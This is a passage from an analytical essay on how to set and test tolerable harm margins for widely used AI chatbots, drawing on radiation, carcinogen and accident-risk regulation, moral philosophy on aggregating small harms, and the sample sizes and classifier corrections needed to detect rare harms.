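Separate margins for vulnerable groups would address the problem. If 1% of interactions involve people in distress and all the harm falls on them, the hypothetical limit allows them an added risk of 2.7 in 100 million per interaction, a hundred times the overall margin. A trial that enrolled only such people could test that figure. But a badly designed subgroup analysis can produce unreliable findings, as Li and colleagues note, so researchers should choose the groups in advance.

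### The margin shrinks as use grows

Because N is in the denominator, ten times as many interactions means a margin one tenth the size. In the table, we assume that every company has a limit of 100 events a year and offers the same chatbot, which adds a risk of one in a billion per interaction.

| Interactions per day | Margin | Extra events per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.7 in ten million | 0.4 | Within the limit |
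| 100 million | 2.7 in a billion | 37 | Within the limit |
| 1 billion | 2.7 in ten billion | 365 | Over the limit |

The chatbot is equally dangerous to a user in every row, but only the largest company exceeds its limit. If that company split its service among 1,000 firms, each handling a million interactions a day, every firm would be within its own limit, but the same 365 events would occur.

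A company can also exceed the limit just by gaining users. ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in two months, reaching 1.2 billion, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. If interactions grew in proportion, keeping to a fixed yearly limit would have required reducing the margin per interaction by one sixth over those two months.

This makes some sense, because a widely used product does more damage if something is wrong with it, and a large company can better afford a large trial. Anterola and colleagues likewise argue that the same model may be unacceptable when anyone can use it but acceptable under tightly restricted access. But a limit for each company doesn't account for the number of companies, so a thousand small providers could each stay within the limit while together doing as much harm as one very large provider.

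### Margins that treat large and small companies alike

The simplest alternative is to fix the rate per interaction. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a "failure budget", a maximum number of failures per 1,000 requests, weighted and set according to how risky the use is. A system that helps decide who gets credit would have a different budget from an internal search tool, even if both run on the same model. Every company offering the same kind of service faces the same standard, which stays fixed as the service grows, so the total number of events rises with use. A rate of one in a billion means 365 events a year at a billion interactions a day, and 3,650 at ten billion.

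A limit per user caps the risk that one person may bear in a year. If the limit is one in a million and a person has 1,000 interactions a year, the margin is one in a billion per interaction. For someone with 10,000 interactions a year it would be one in ten billion, so a company would have to decide whether to set the margin for its typical users or its heaviest ones. A limit per user is a natural fit for shifts in mood or belief, since these accumulate within a person, but it still allows total harm to grow with the number of users.

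Regulators could instead set one total for the whole industry and divide it in proportion to use. If companies together had five billion interactions a day, a total of 100 events a year would give each of them a margin of about 5.5 in 100 billion. Splitting a company would no longer give it a larger margin, and the total would stay fixed. But the margin would still shrink as AI use grew, so a careful company's margin would shrink when its competitors expanded.

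An industry total also requires someone to count interactions and enforce the shares. Anterola and colleagues favor common minimum thresholds because a company with weak thresholds pressures its competitors to relax theirs. For cyberattacks, they note that no existing body has the power to enforce such a minimum across companies.

### The break-even margin

None of these rules considers what people gain from an interaction. If each one brings a benefit b, in the same unit as h, the total benefit is N × b. It equals the total harm when

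δ = b / h

N cancels out, so this break-even margin is the same for a company of any size. If an average interaction is worth one cent more than the best alternative, and a serious event counts as a $10 million loss, the margin is one in a billion.

The break-even margin is an upper limit, and a sensible target would be lower. With a billion interactions a day, the benefits in this example would be worth $3.65 billion a year, and the 365 extra events allowed at break-even would cancel all of that. Regulators could require a product to keep most of its benefit, much as they require a new drug to keep a share of the old drug's effect. If harm were allowed to offset only a tenth of the benefit, the margin would fall to one in ten billion.

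The calculation also lets small gains for many people outweigh a catastrophe for a few. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for deciding how to run AI systems, permits this for some harms and forbids it for others. For a failure with a monetary cost, such as a mistaken refund, it multiplies the probability by the damage and subtracts the result from the benefit. For a severe clinical error or a leak of sensitive personal data, it sets a maximum probability per request, whatever the benefit. This returns the most serious harms to a fixed rate, so their total still grows with use.

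Abbas and colleagues subtract costs from benefits rather than dividing one by the other, because a ratio favors systems that do very little. If each correct answer is worth $1, a system that answers 20% of requests correctly at one cent per request has a ratio of 20, while one that answers 90% correctly at ten cents per request has a ratio of 9. But the second system produces a net benefit of 80 cents per request, and the first only 19. When people disagree about how to convert costs into benefits, they recommend showing the results for a range of conversion rates.

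A break-even margin conflicts with how drug regulators treat benefits. A larger b allows a product to do more harm, so a company has a reason to estimate b optimistically. The European Medicines Agency counts a product's advantages only after a trial has demonstrated them, not when a company sets the margin. It advises companies to name any expected advantage in the trial's plan and test for it alongside the main outcome. Passing a non-inferiority test does not guarantee approval, because the agency still weighs all the benefits and risks together.

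An AI company could follow the same order by setting its margin without counting any benefit, then measuring harm and benefit in the same trial and weighing them at the end. Or it could use a break-even margin based only on benefits demonstrated in earlier trials, taking the low end of the interval, as regulators do with M1. If the estimated benefit were one cent per interaction, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.8 cents, b would be 0.2 cents and the break-even margin would be one in five billion. If the interval included zero, the margin would be zero, and no trial could show that the product met it. A product with no demonstrated benefit would therefore need a margin from one of the other rules.

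## What total harm could count as negligible

We get the margin for one interaction by dividing a tolerable yearly total of harm by the number of interactions in a year. That total depends on how much harm people are willing to accept, so it can't be derived from statistics alone. Regulators of radiation, carcinogens and industrial accidents have had to choose similar limits. Applied to a single chatbot, their limits would give margins that differ by a factor of several thousand. Much of the difference arises because some regulators limit the risk to each person, while others limit the combined harm to everyone.

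### Exemption levels in radiation protection

Regulators generally assume that every dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer. But almost everything is slightly radioactive, including the human body, and regulators could not license every luminous watch and smoke detector. They therefore exempt sources that give very small doses.

The sievert measures a dose of radiation by the damage it is likely to do. Natural sources give a typical person about 2,000 microsieverts, or millionths of a sievert, each year. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Principles for the Exemption of Radiation Sources and Practices from Regulatory Control* (1988), the first international consensus on the subject, set two levels for exempting a source from regulation. A person should receive no more than about 10 microsieverts a year from an exempt source, which is 0.5% of the natural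 dose. The doses of everyone exposed should also add up to no more than about 1 person-sievert for each year of the activity, which is the total when 100,000 people receive 10 microsieverts each.

An expert group had derived the individual level in a draft that Cunningham (1988), in *International Guidance on the De Minimis Issue*, sent to colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission:

1. Find a risk that people would not bother to reduce. The group cited a common view that few people would spend their own money to reduce a one-in-100,000 yearly risk of death, and that even fewer would do so for one in a million.
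2. Treat a yearly risk of between one in a million and one in ten million as trivial.
3. Divide by the risk per unit of dose, which the group put at about 1% per sievert. This gives 10 to 100 microsieverts a year.

The group also compared these doses with natural radiation, which varies from place to place. People ignore this variation when they move house or go on holiday, so the group thought a dose much smaller than the variation could count as trivial. But people may ignore it only because they have never heard of it. The group admitted that few people know how large such risks are, and expected that some would want more control whatever level was chosen.

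Regulators use the bottom of the range because one person may be exposed to several exempt sources, according to the IAEA's draft guide *Application of the Concept of Exemption* (2021).

The 1988 levels included a collective dose because an individual limit does not restrict how many people are exposed. The expert group treated total damage to health as proportional to the collective dose. The collective level would be stricter than the individual one for a consumer product with millions of users, but not for a device with only a few. Regulators could exempt an activity below the collective level without comparing the alternatives in detail, because so little harm was at stake. They could still exempt an activity above it if a detailed comparison favored doing so.

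Later estimates of the risk are about five times higher, at roughly 5% per sievert. By those estimates, 10 microsieverts carries a one-in-two-million risk of fatal cancer, and 1 person-sievert causes about 0.05 deaths. If 1.2 billion people each received 10 microsieverts a year, we would expect about 600 deaths a year, even though nobody would have exceeded the individual level.

The 1996 edition of the international standard still included the collective level, but the current one, which the IAEA published in 2014, keeps only the 10 microsieverts per person. Regulators can also exempt a source if controlling it would not reduce doses or risks enough to be worthwhile. In 2007 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice the standards largely follow, had warned against predicting cancer deaths by adding up tiny doses across huge populations, because the risk at such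 doses is so uncertain. That uncertainty is a good reason to distrust the figure of 600 deaths, but the deaths will still occur if the risk really is proportional to the dose.

### Rules that come with an exemption

To qualify for an exemption, an activity must involve only a small dose and must also be justified, meaning that its benefits outweigh its harms. The final version of the IAEA's guide, *Application of the Concept of Exemption*, appeared in November 2023 (Izumoto and Ogino, 2024, *Review of IAEA General Safety Guide GSG-17*). It rules out the unnecessary use of radioactive substances in toys and jewelry as unjustified. A similar rule for AI would prevent a company from defending a feature that does slight harm and no good on the ground that it passed a non-inferiority test.

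The 1988 draft also says that nobody should escape control by splitting an activity into smaller parts. Applied to AI, this rule would stop a large company from escaping control by dividing itself into a thousand small ones. If a material contains several radioactive substances, they share one allowance. Regulators divide the amount of each substance by its own exemption level, and the results must add up to no more than 1.

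The levels also depend on what regulators can practically control. For large quantities of naturally radioactive material, the criterion is about 1,000 microsieverts a year, 100 times the usual level, because natural background doses are of similar size. The 2021 draft guide calls the general criteria subjective and says regulators have to make value judgments to apply them.

Above the exemption level, radiation users have traditionally had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even within the legal limits. In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed dropping this principle. CAI's *Longtime radiation safety rule 'ALARA' on the chopping block* (2026) quotes an assurance that the existing limits keep doses well below levels associated with health risk. The co-chair of a local nuclear advisory committee replied that those limits do not protect the most vulnerable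 people. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, the physicist Edwin Lyman argues that the change would expose people to more radiation just to save the industry money.

Whatever the margin, a company whose chatbot passes the test could treat the remaining harm as permitted. Under an ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") rule, the company would still have to fix any harm that was cheap to fix.

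### One in a million

For carcinogens, the best-known threshold is a one-in-a-million risk of cancer over a lifetime. In 1961 the statisticians Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan proposed treating a substance as virtually safe if the risk was below one in 100 million. The FDA proposed the same figure in 1973 for traces of animal drugs in meat, but settled on one in a million in 1977 because the lower figure seemed too restrictive. Kathryn Kelly, who traced this history in 1991, concluded that the one-in-a-million threshold never had a sound scientific or social basis.

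A one-in-a-million lifetime risk, spread over 70 years, is about one in 70 million a year. That is roughly 35 times stricter than a threshold of 10 microsieverts a year, at current risk estimates. A threshold therefore needs to state the period it covers. If a company allowed a one-in-a-million risk per conversation rather than per lifetime, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year for 70 years would face a total risk of about 7%.

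US agencies have not applied the number uniformly. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency decided that a lifetime cancer risk of about one in 10,000 could be acceptable for the people most exposed to benzene, while aiming to keep as many people as possible below one in a million. In 1987 Curtis Travis and colleagues reviewed 132 federal decisions about carcinogens and found that agencies rarely acted on risks below about one in 10,000 when few people were exposed, but tolerated only about one in a million when the whole US population was. In effect, the acceptable individual risk shrank as the number of people exposed grew, as it does in the formula for a margin.

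### Limits for one person and for society

The British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, sets separate limits on risk to individuals and to society. In 2001 it called a yearly risk of death below one in a million "broadly acceptable" and a risk above one in 10,000 intolerable for members of the public. Between the two, companies must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. It also considered the risk from a single site intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen there more often than once in 5,000 years.

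The Netherlands has used a steeper scale for industrial sites. An accident that kills ten people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 no more than once in ten million years. The larger accident has to be 100 times rarer although it kills ten times as many people, so the rule treats one large accident as worse than several small ones that kill the same number of people in total.

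A limit on individual risk allows any number of deaths if enough people are exposed. A limit on the total prevents that, but on its own it allows nearly all the risk to fall on a few people, such as chatbot users in acute distress.

The accident limits are a poor model for most AI harms because they apply to deaths in one event at one site. A chatbot that contributed to 500 suicides a year across 50 countries would never cause many deaths in a single event. A limit on total harm has to add up the harm from separate events over the whole year.

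### What people have proposed for AI

AI companies have mostly chosen their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, in what Anterola and colleagues describe as an ad hoc manner with little justification. They propose comparing thresholds by expected harm instead. For cyberattacks, they divide crime into ten types and estimate the added harm from each type if anyone can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. For theft of passwords by phishing, for example, they start from 80 million attempts a year and assume that AI adds 20% more, of which 12% succeed and cost $10,000 each:

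80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

All ten types together come to $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with $1 billion, a figure from laws in California and New York. Those laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

The total rests partly on the researchers' own guesses and partly on estimates of existing cybercrime, which range from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Across that range, the added harm would be $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, still well above $1 billion. The researchers also leave out the use of AI for defense. If defensive use offset three quarters of the harm from common, low-skill attacks, the total would fall to about $31 billion. For biological weapons, they conclude that there is too little evidence to set a numerical threshold.

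About 73% of their total comes from common attacks such as phishing, each of which does far less damage than the single catastrophes that the laws cover. The laws also use $1 billion to define a catastrophe, which does not imply that $999 million of damage is acceptable. For a system with a billion interactions a day, a yearly limit of $1 billion would allow about a quarter of a cent of damage per interaction.

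Current law barely addresses how much diffuse harm is acceptable. California's law counts only deaths from a single incident, so scattered mental health crises fall outside its definition. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative systems that cause significant harm, and its preamble includes harms that accumulate over time, but the Act does not put a number on "significant". The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the manipulation of large populations, but it calls for companies to set their own acceptable level of this risk.

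In the table, we apply the limits from other fields to the hypothetical system from the previous section. We assume it has 365 million users, each with 1,000 interactions a year.

| Limit | Deaths or cancers allowed per year | Margin per interaction |
|---|---|---|
| One-in-a-million risk of death per person per year (UK) | 365 | One in a billion |
| 10 microsieverts per person per year | About 180 | One in 2 billion |
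| 50 deaths per year in total | 50 | One in 7 billion |
| One-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer per person | About 5 | One in 70 billion |
| 1 person-sievert per year in total | 0.05 | One in 7 trillion |

None of these standards helps directly with loneliness or false beliefs, since they all concern death or cancer.

### Many small harms

To put slight and serious harms into one total, we need to know whether enough slight ones can equal a serious one. The simplest method is to convert every harm into money and add up the amounts. Suppose a chatbot slightly annoys a million people, each of whom would pay ten cents to avoid the annoyance, and a regulator values preventing a death at $10 million. By this method, the million annoyances are together as bad as a hundredth of a death, and a billion annoyances a day would be as bad as ten deaths a day.

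The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if its own effect is imperceptible. This is a reply to the objection that each such harm is too small to matter. He imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. Once all of them have pressed, every victim is in agony, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

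This applies directly to repeated conversations with one person, if the effects build up. A company responsible for a thousand such conversations could not excuse itself by pointing out that each one had little effect. If the person used several companies' chatbots, Parfit's principle would count against each company, even one whose contribution was imperceptible.

In 2011 Shelly Kagan offered another explanation of what the torturers do wrong. If a victim reports no pain at the start and agony at the end, then some press of the button must change the report. Nobody knows which press it will be, so each has some chance of doing real harm, and the expected harm of one press equals the average. Julia Nefsky replied that pain has vague boundaries, so it may be that no single press makes a difference. If Kagan is right, multiplying the average harm by the number of interactions gives the correct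 total. But on Nefsky's view, even a perfect study of one conversation might find no harm, although a thousand conversations would do a great deal of harm.

But Parfit's victims each end up in agony, while the million users are each only slightly annoyed. Defenders of limited aggregation hold that no number of such trivial harms outweighs a grave one. In the standard example, which T. M. Scanlon gave in 1998, a worker at a television station is trapped and suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing the worker immediately would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon argued that the station should not wait for the match to end, however many people are watching.

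Limited aggregation still allows some harms to be added together. In 2014 Alex Voorhoeve proposed that a lesser harm counts against a greater one only if it is serious enough by comparison. On this view, enough lost legs might outweigh a death, but no number of headaches would.

Critics reply with a chain of comparisons. One death seems less bad than a large number of people losing both legs, which seems less bad than a much larger number losing one leg, and so on down to headaches. If every step is right, some number of headaches is worse than a death. Defenders have to reject a step or deny that the comparisons can be chained together. Alastair Norcross added in 1997 that societies already make such trades when they keep speed limits higher because most people would rather arrive sooner, even though lower limits would save lives.

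Under limited aggregation, slight annoyances caused by an AI system would not count toward the allowance for deaths and crises. Researchers would first have to check that the harm is slight for everyone, not only on average.

### Small risks of death

A one-in-a-million chance of death is harder to classify under limited aggregation, because the probability is trivial but the harm is not. If a million people each face this risk independently, we expect one death, and the chance of at least one is about 63%.

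Some philosophers judge a risk by how it affects each person's prospects. Johann Frick, who defended a version of this view in 2015, considers a mass vaccination program that improves every child's prospects, although a few children will die from side effects. Beforehand, each child has a good reason to accept the vaccine, so nobody has a strong complaint against the program. By the same reasoning, a small benefit to every chatbot user could justify a one-in-a-million risk to each of them.

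Others judge a risk by its outcome. If enough people each face a one-in-a-million chance of death, somebody will probably die, and that person's complaint is about the death rather than the small chance of it. If trivial benefits can never outweigh a death, a slightly more convenient chatbot cannot justify the risk, however many people use it. The usual reply is that this would forbid much of ordinary life, including flights and parcel deliveries, which also occasionally kill people while bringing modest benefits to many.

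The view based on prospects has a problem with scale. If each of 1.2 billion users faces a one-in-a-million risk of death, about 1,200 deaths are expected, but each user's complaint is no stronger than it would be if there were only ten users. The view also makes the acceptability of the risk depend oddly on ignorance, because the risk would become unacceptable if the company knew in advance who was going to die.

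| View | A million slight annoyances | A million people with a one-in-a-million risk of death each |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all harms | As bad as 0.01 deaths, at the prices above | As bad as one death |
| Parfit's principle | Wrong if they combine into serious harm to someone | Wrong to dismiss each risk as too small, because together they will probably kill someone |
| Limited aggregation, judged by outcomes | Can never outweigh a death | Trivial benefits cannot justify it |
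| Limited aggregation, judged by prospects | Can never outweigh a death | A small benefit to each person can justify it |

The choice of view affects which margin makes sense. If only each person's prospects matter, a company should limit the risk per user and can ignore the number of users. If the total number of deaths also matters, it should limit that too. I find it hard to accept that 1,200 deaths are no more objectionable than one, so I think a widely used system needs both limits.

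### Objections to ignoring small risks

Some people would treat any risk below a certain probability as zero. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon suggested a cutoff of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because healthy men of that age do not worry about it.

Parfit replied with the example of nuclear engineers who ignore every chance of one in a million or less. A reactor has many components, and each might have a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically. With enough reactors, a catastrophe would soon occur. A company whose AI system has a billion conversations a day would make the same mistake if it ignored a one-in-a-million risk in each conversation.

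The size of a risk also depends on how narrowly we describe it. The chance that a chatbot contributes to a crisis in Leeds next Tuesday afternoon may be negligible, while the chance that it contributes to one somewhere this year is close to 100%. Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson raised this kind of problem in 2020 when arguing against ignoring small risks. One solution is to apply the cutoff to the whole activity instead of its parts, but then someone has to define the activity. Under the expert group's draft that Cunningham circulated, an activity counts as separate only if it has its own identifiable group of exposed people and similar activities do not significantly affect their doses. Chatbots from different companies would often fail this condition, since many people use more than one, so regulators might have to treat the whole industry as a single activity.

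The law does not always allow exceptions for tiny risks. In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes that had caused cancer in animals, because it estimated the lifetime cancer risk to people at no more than one in 9 million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other. A federal appeals court overturned the approvals in 1987, because Congress had banned cancer-causing dyes without exempting small risks.

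These objections still leave room for exemptions, because regulators have limited time and money and would neglect larger risks if they examined every minor one. But leaving a risk unregulated is different from counting it as zero. A regulator could exempt a small chatbot company from running a trial and still count its users when estimating the industry's total harm.

### Who should choose

Developers know their systems best, but they also gain the most from a wide margin, which makes a trial cheaper and more likely to pass. A failed trial could delay a product worth billions of dollars.

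Anterola and colleagues compare how two companies' policies treated models with similar capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified it as a high cyber risk under its own policy, and added safeguards and a program to control access. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it did not require Anthropic to restrict the model, though the company could still do so voluntarily. California's law would not have closed this gap, because it penalizes companies only for breaking their own frameworks, however weak those are.

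A company can also reinterpret an existing threshold. Anthropic's policy has one for models that significantly help people make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 the company said that many existing models already met this description if read literally, but that this reading did not match the risks the policy was meant to address and it would probably revise the wording. This explanation may be reasonable, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer moved a threshold for a good reason or because its product had failed, so someone other than the developer should approve such changes.

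Medical researchers have a similar problem. Willems and colleagues suggest that non-inferiority trials are "acceptable-inferiority trials", which raises the question of who finds the inferiority acceptable. They reviewed the plans of trials with death as an outcome and found only one that justified its margin on clinical grounds. The others copied theirs from earlier studies or gave no reason. Patients often do not know they are being asked to accept a margin. In a study of 50 antibiotic trials that Willems and colleagues cite, lay readers thought only 11 of the information leaflets explained the trial's purpose, and experts thought only one did.

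Willems and colleagues recommend involving patients in choosing a margin. Researchers have tried doing this through exercises in which patients trade one outcome against another, and through surveys in which patients and doctors revise their answers over several rounds. An AI company could likewise ask users how much added risk of a crisis they would accept in return for the chatbot's benefits.

However, people other than the user are also at risk. If a chatbot encourages a user toward violence, the person that user harms never agreed to the risk, and neither did voters who lose an election because a chatbot shifted other people's votes. The median user may also be a poor judge of how much harm is negligible, because most users get the benefits while a small minority bears nearly all the risk. A panel would need to include people who have been through a mental health crisis, and the other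 members should not be able to outvote them simply because they are few.

Regulators are better placed to represent everyone and to set a total for a whole industry, but they depend on companies for data, and companies lobby them. This pressure can be toward a narrower margin as well as a wider one. Willems and colleagues point out that a very narrow margin can protect the makers of an existing treatment. Similarly, a large AI company might support a margin so strict that only it could afford the trial.

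The best arrangement is probably for a regulator to set the tolerable total, after consulting the people exposed, and for developers to propose how to measure the harm. Where no regulator has set a total, a company could ask an outside panel to choose one before the trial begins. The company could then publish the panel's reasons and who paid for its work.

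## How much data a small margin needs

The margin largely determines how many people a study must include. Halving the margin quadruples that number, so the tiny margins needed when a system has billions of interactions can require more data than any company has.

### Shifts in an average

A non-inferiority trial passes when the estimated harm plus 1.96 standard errors is below δ. If the system has no effect, the estimate will be below 0.84 standard errors in 80% of trials. The trial therefore has 80% power if δ is 1.96 + 0.84, or about 2.8, standard errors. With n people per arm, the standard error is √(2/n) SD, so

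n = 2 × 2.8² / δ² ≈ 15.7 / δ²

| Margin (SD) | People per arm if there is no harm | People per arm if the true harm is half the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 1,570 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 70,000 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 628,000 |
| 0.001 | 15.7 million | 63 million |

The numbers in the last column are larger because the trial has to distinguish the true harm from the margin, and the gap between them is half as wide. Penn State's course page *Sample Size and Power* says that most investigators assume a true difference of zero, and calls that assumption optimistic.

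The margin derived earlier for a chatbot with 100 million users is about 0.0004 SD. Testing it would take about 100 million people in each of two arms, or 200 million in total, which is twice the number of people who use the chatbot.

Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by measuring mood both before and after the trial. If the two scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first score cuts the required sample by about half. This helps a company that needs 17,400 people per arm much more than one that needs 100 million, which would still need about 50 million.

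### When no events occur

Rare events need a different calculation. Suppose n interactions take place without a crisis. If each interaction has a probability p of a crisis, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. At any higher risk, at least one crisis would occur more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the risk.

If no events occur in n trials, the rule of three puts the upper 95% limit on the event rate at about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were claiming that their operations had no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above about 6%. The rule works for samples of more than 30. It puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side,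 so its limit is slightly lower than that of a two-sided 95% interval, which is about 3.7/n.

The margin of 2.7 in ten billion from an earlier section allows 100 serious events a year at a billion interactions a day. To show by the rule of three that a system meets this margin, a company would need about 11 billion interactions without a serious event, which is 11 days of traffic. But even if the system's true risk were half the margin, it would have only about a 22% chance of passing this test.

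The company would also have to observe every event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a study with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Someone may have a crisis at home a week after a conversation, and the company may never hear of it. If it learns of only one event in ten, it needs ten times as many interactions, or about 110 days of traffic.

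*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 1% of the 11 billion interactions involve people in distress, the upper bound on their risk is a hundred times the bound for all users.

### Events that would happen anyway

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of all events of a given kind, whatever caused them, so it is most useful when the event almost never happens without the product. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a safety study of a painkiller suspected of harming the liver. If none of 1,250 patients had developed liver problems, the researchers could have ruled out a rate above 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected some patients to develop liver problems even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of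 similar size.

With two arms and a baseline risk of p, the number of interactions needed in each arm is about

n = 15.7 × p × (1 − p) / δ²

Suppose a crisis would follow one in 1,000 interactions anyway, and the margin is one extra crisis in 10,000 interactions. Each arm of the trial then needs about 1.6 million interactions. About 1,600 crises would be expected in each arm at the baseline rate, and the trial would have to rule out an excess of about 160.

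Testing for a margin of 2.7 in ten billion is impractical even when the baseline is very low. If a crisis follows one interaction in a million anyway, each arm needs about 210 trillion interactions. At a billion interactions a day, divided between the arms, the trial would take more than 1,100 years.

The 11-day figure therefore applies only if someone can identify the crises that the chatbot caused. A committee of experts could review each case, as in the diabetes trials. But those committees only had to decide whether a heart attack had occurred, while a chatbot committee would have to judge whether the person would have had a crisis without the chatbot.

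### Many interactions by the same person

The calculations so far treat every interaction as independent. But someone who is anxious in one conversation will probably be anxious in the next, so 20 conversations with one person provide less information than one conversation with each of 20 people. If all of a person's conversations are in the same arm, researchers should multiply the required number by the design effect,

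1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of conversations per person and ρ is the correlation between two conversations by the same person. With 20 conversations per person and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The trial that needed 1.6 million interactions per arm would then need about 4.5 million, from about 227,000 people.

However many conversations one person has, they provide no more information than 1/ρ independent ones, or ten in this example. A company that already has long records for each user therefore gains little by extending them and has to include more users.

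Signs of distress do seem to cluster this way. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, and 0.07% of users in a given week, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the average user sent 20 messages a week and these signs appeared at random, nearly 0.2% of users would have shown them. The lower figure of 0.07% suggests that many of the messages with these signs came from the same people, although OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially.

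Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, tested how much this matters using Facebook data on ads, search results and News Feed stories. They set up experiments in which the treatment had no average effect and counted how often each statistical method found one. Allowing for repeated observations of the same user was often enough to get reasonable error rates. But when treatments did have effects, researchers sometimes also had to allow for different users seeing the same item. Chatbot conversations can be linked similarly if, for example, many people ask about the same alarming news story.

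Assigning each conversation to an arm separately would avoid part of the problem, because each person would serve as their own comparison. But if the first conversation changes someone's mood or beliefs, the change may carry over into the next, which could be in the other arm. Researchers studying lasting effects therefore usually have to assign each person to a single arm.

### When classifier errors outnumber the harms

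Nobody can read 11 billion conversations, so companies use AI classifiers to find the harmful ones. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones it does not flag.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. In a million conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. OpenAI describes the same problem and accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

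Researchers can correct for these errors with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out,

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating sensitivity and specificity from conversations that people have labeled. For rare harms, though, a tiny error in the specificity estimate can greatly change the corrected rate. If the researchers in the example estimated specificity at 99.91% instead of the true 99.90%, their corrected rate would be twice the true one. If they estimated it at 99.89%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. To measure specificity to within 0.001 percentage points, they would need people to label about 38 million harmless conversations.

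Actual validation sets are much smaller. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The classifiers found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. Because the sample was so large, the sampling error is only about 0.004 percentage points either way, but the researchers had checked the classifiers against human ratings of just 50 conversations. The classifiers gave the same severity rating as the human in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%.

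A false-alarm rate of only 0.05% would mean most of the flagged conversations were not severe cases. To rule out a rate that high using the rule of three, people would have to label about 6,000 harmless conversations and find no false alarms. It would be less work to read a few hundred of the flagged conversations and count the real cases. But this would not reveal the cases the classifiers missed, and an initial filter had already removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

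Sharma and colleagues also searched for users who had actually made value judgments that were not their own, and found none. If the classifier caught every case, the rule of three would put the rate below about two in a million. But they had no real examples to test the classifier on, and they warn that finding no cases does not show there were none.

A classifier can also miss nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automated check passed all 100 test conversations, but human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. An AI judge often detected such problems, but the developers had not connected its quality scores to the check, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. When a classifier flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen formula cannot recover the true rate.

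False alarms that are equally common in both arms of a randomized trial cancel out on average, but they still add noise, and missed cases shrink the measured difference between the arms. Suppose the trial with a baseline of one in 1,000 and a margin of one in 10,000 uses a classifier with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%. An increase of one in 10,000 would then appear about half as large, among a much larger number of false alarms. Each arm would need about 68 million interactions instead of 1.6 million.

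A classifier can work better on one model's responses than on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using one correction for both models can then bias the comparison. If specificity is 99.90% for one model and 99.89% for the other, false alarms alone create a difference of one in 10,000, which equals the margin. More data would narrow the confidence interval without removing this bias.

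### Dropout and insensitive measures

Dropout can also hide a harm. Suppose a chatbot makes some people feel so bad that an extra 1% of its users quit the trial, and their mood is one SD worse than average. Without them, average mood in the chatbot arm looks about 0.01 SD better than it is. Even with a million people per arm, the estimate could then be very precise and still miss a harm of 0.01 SD.

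Random error in a questionnaire has a similar effect when researchers measure harm in SDs. If half the variance in mood scores is random error, a true harm of 0.1 SD appears as about 0.07 SD. A larger sample does not correct this loss of assay sensitivity.

### Experiments on large platforms

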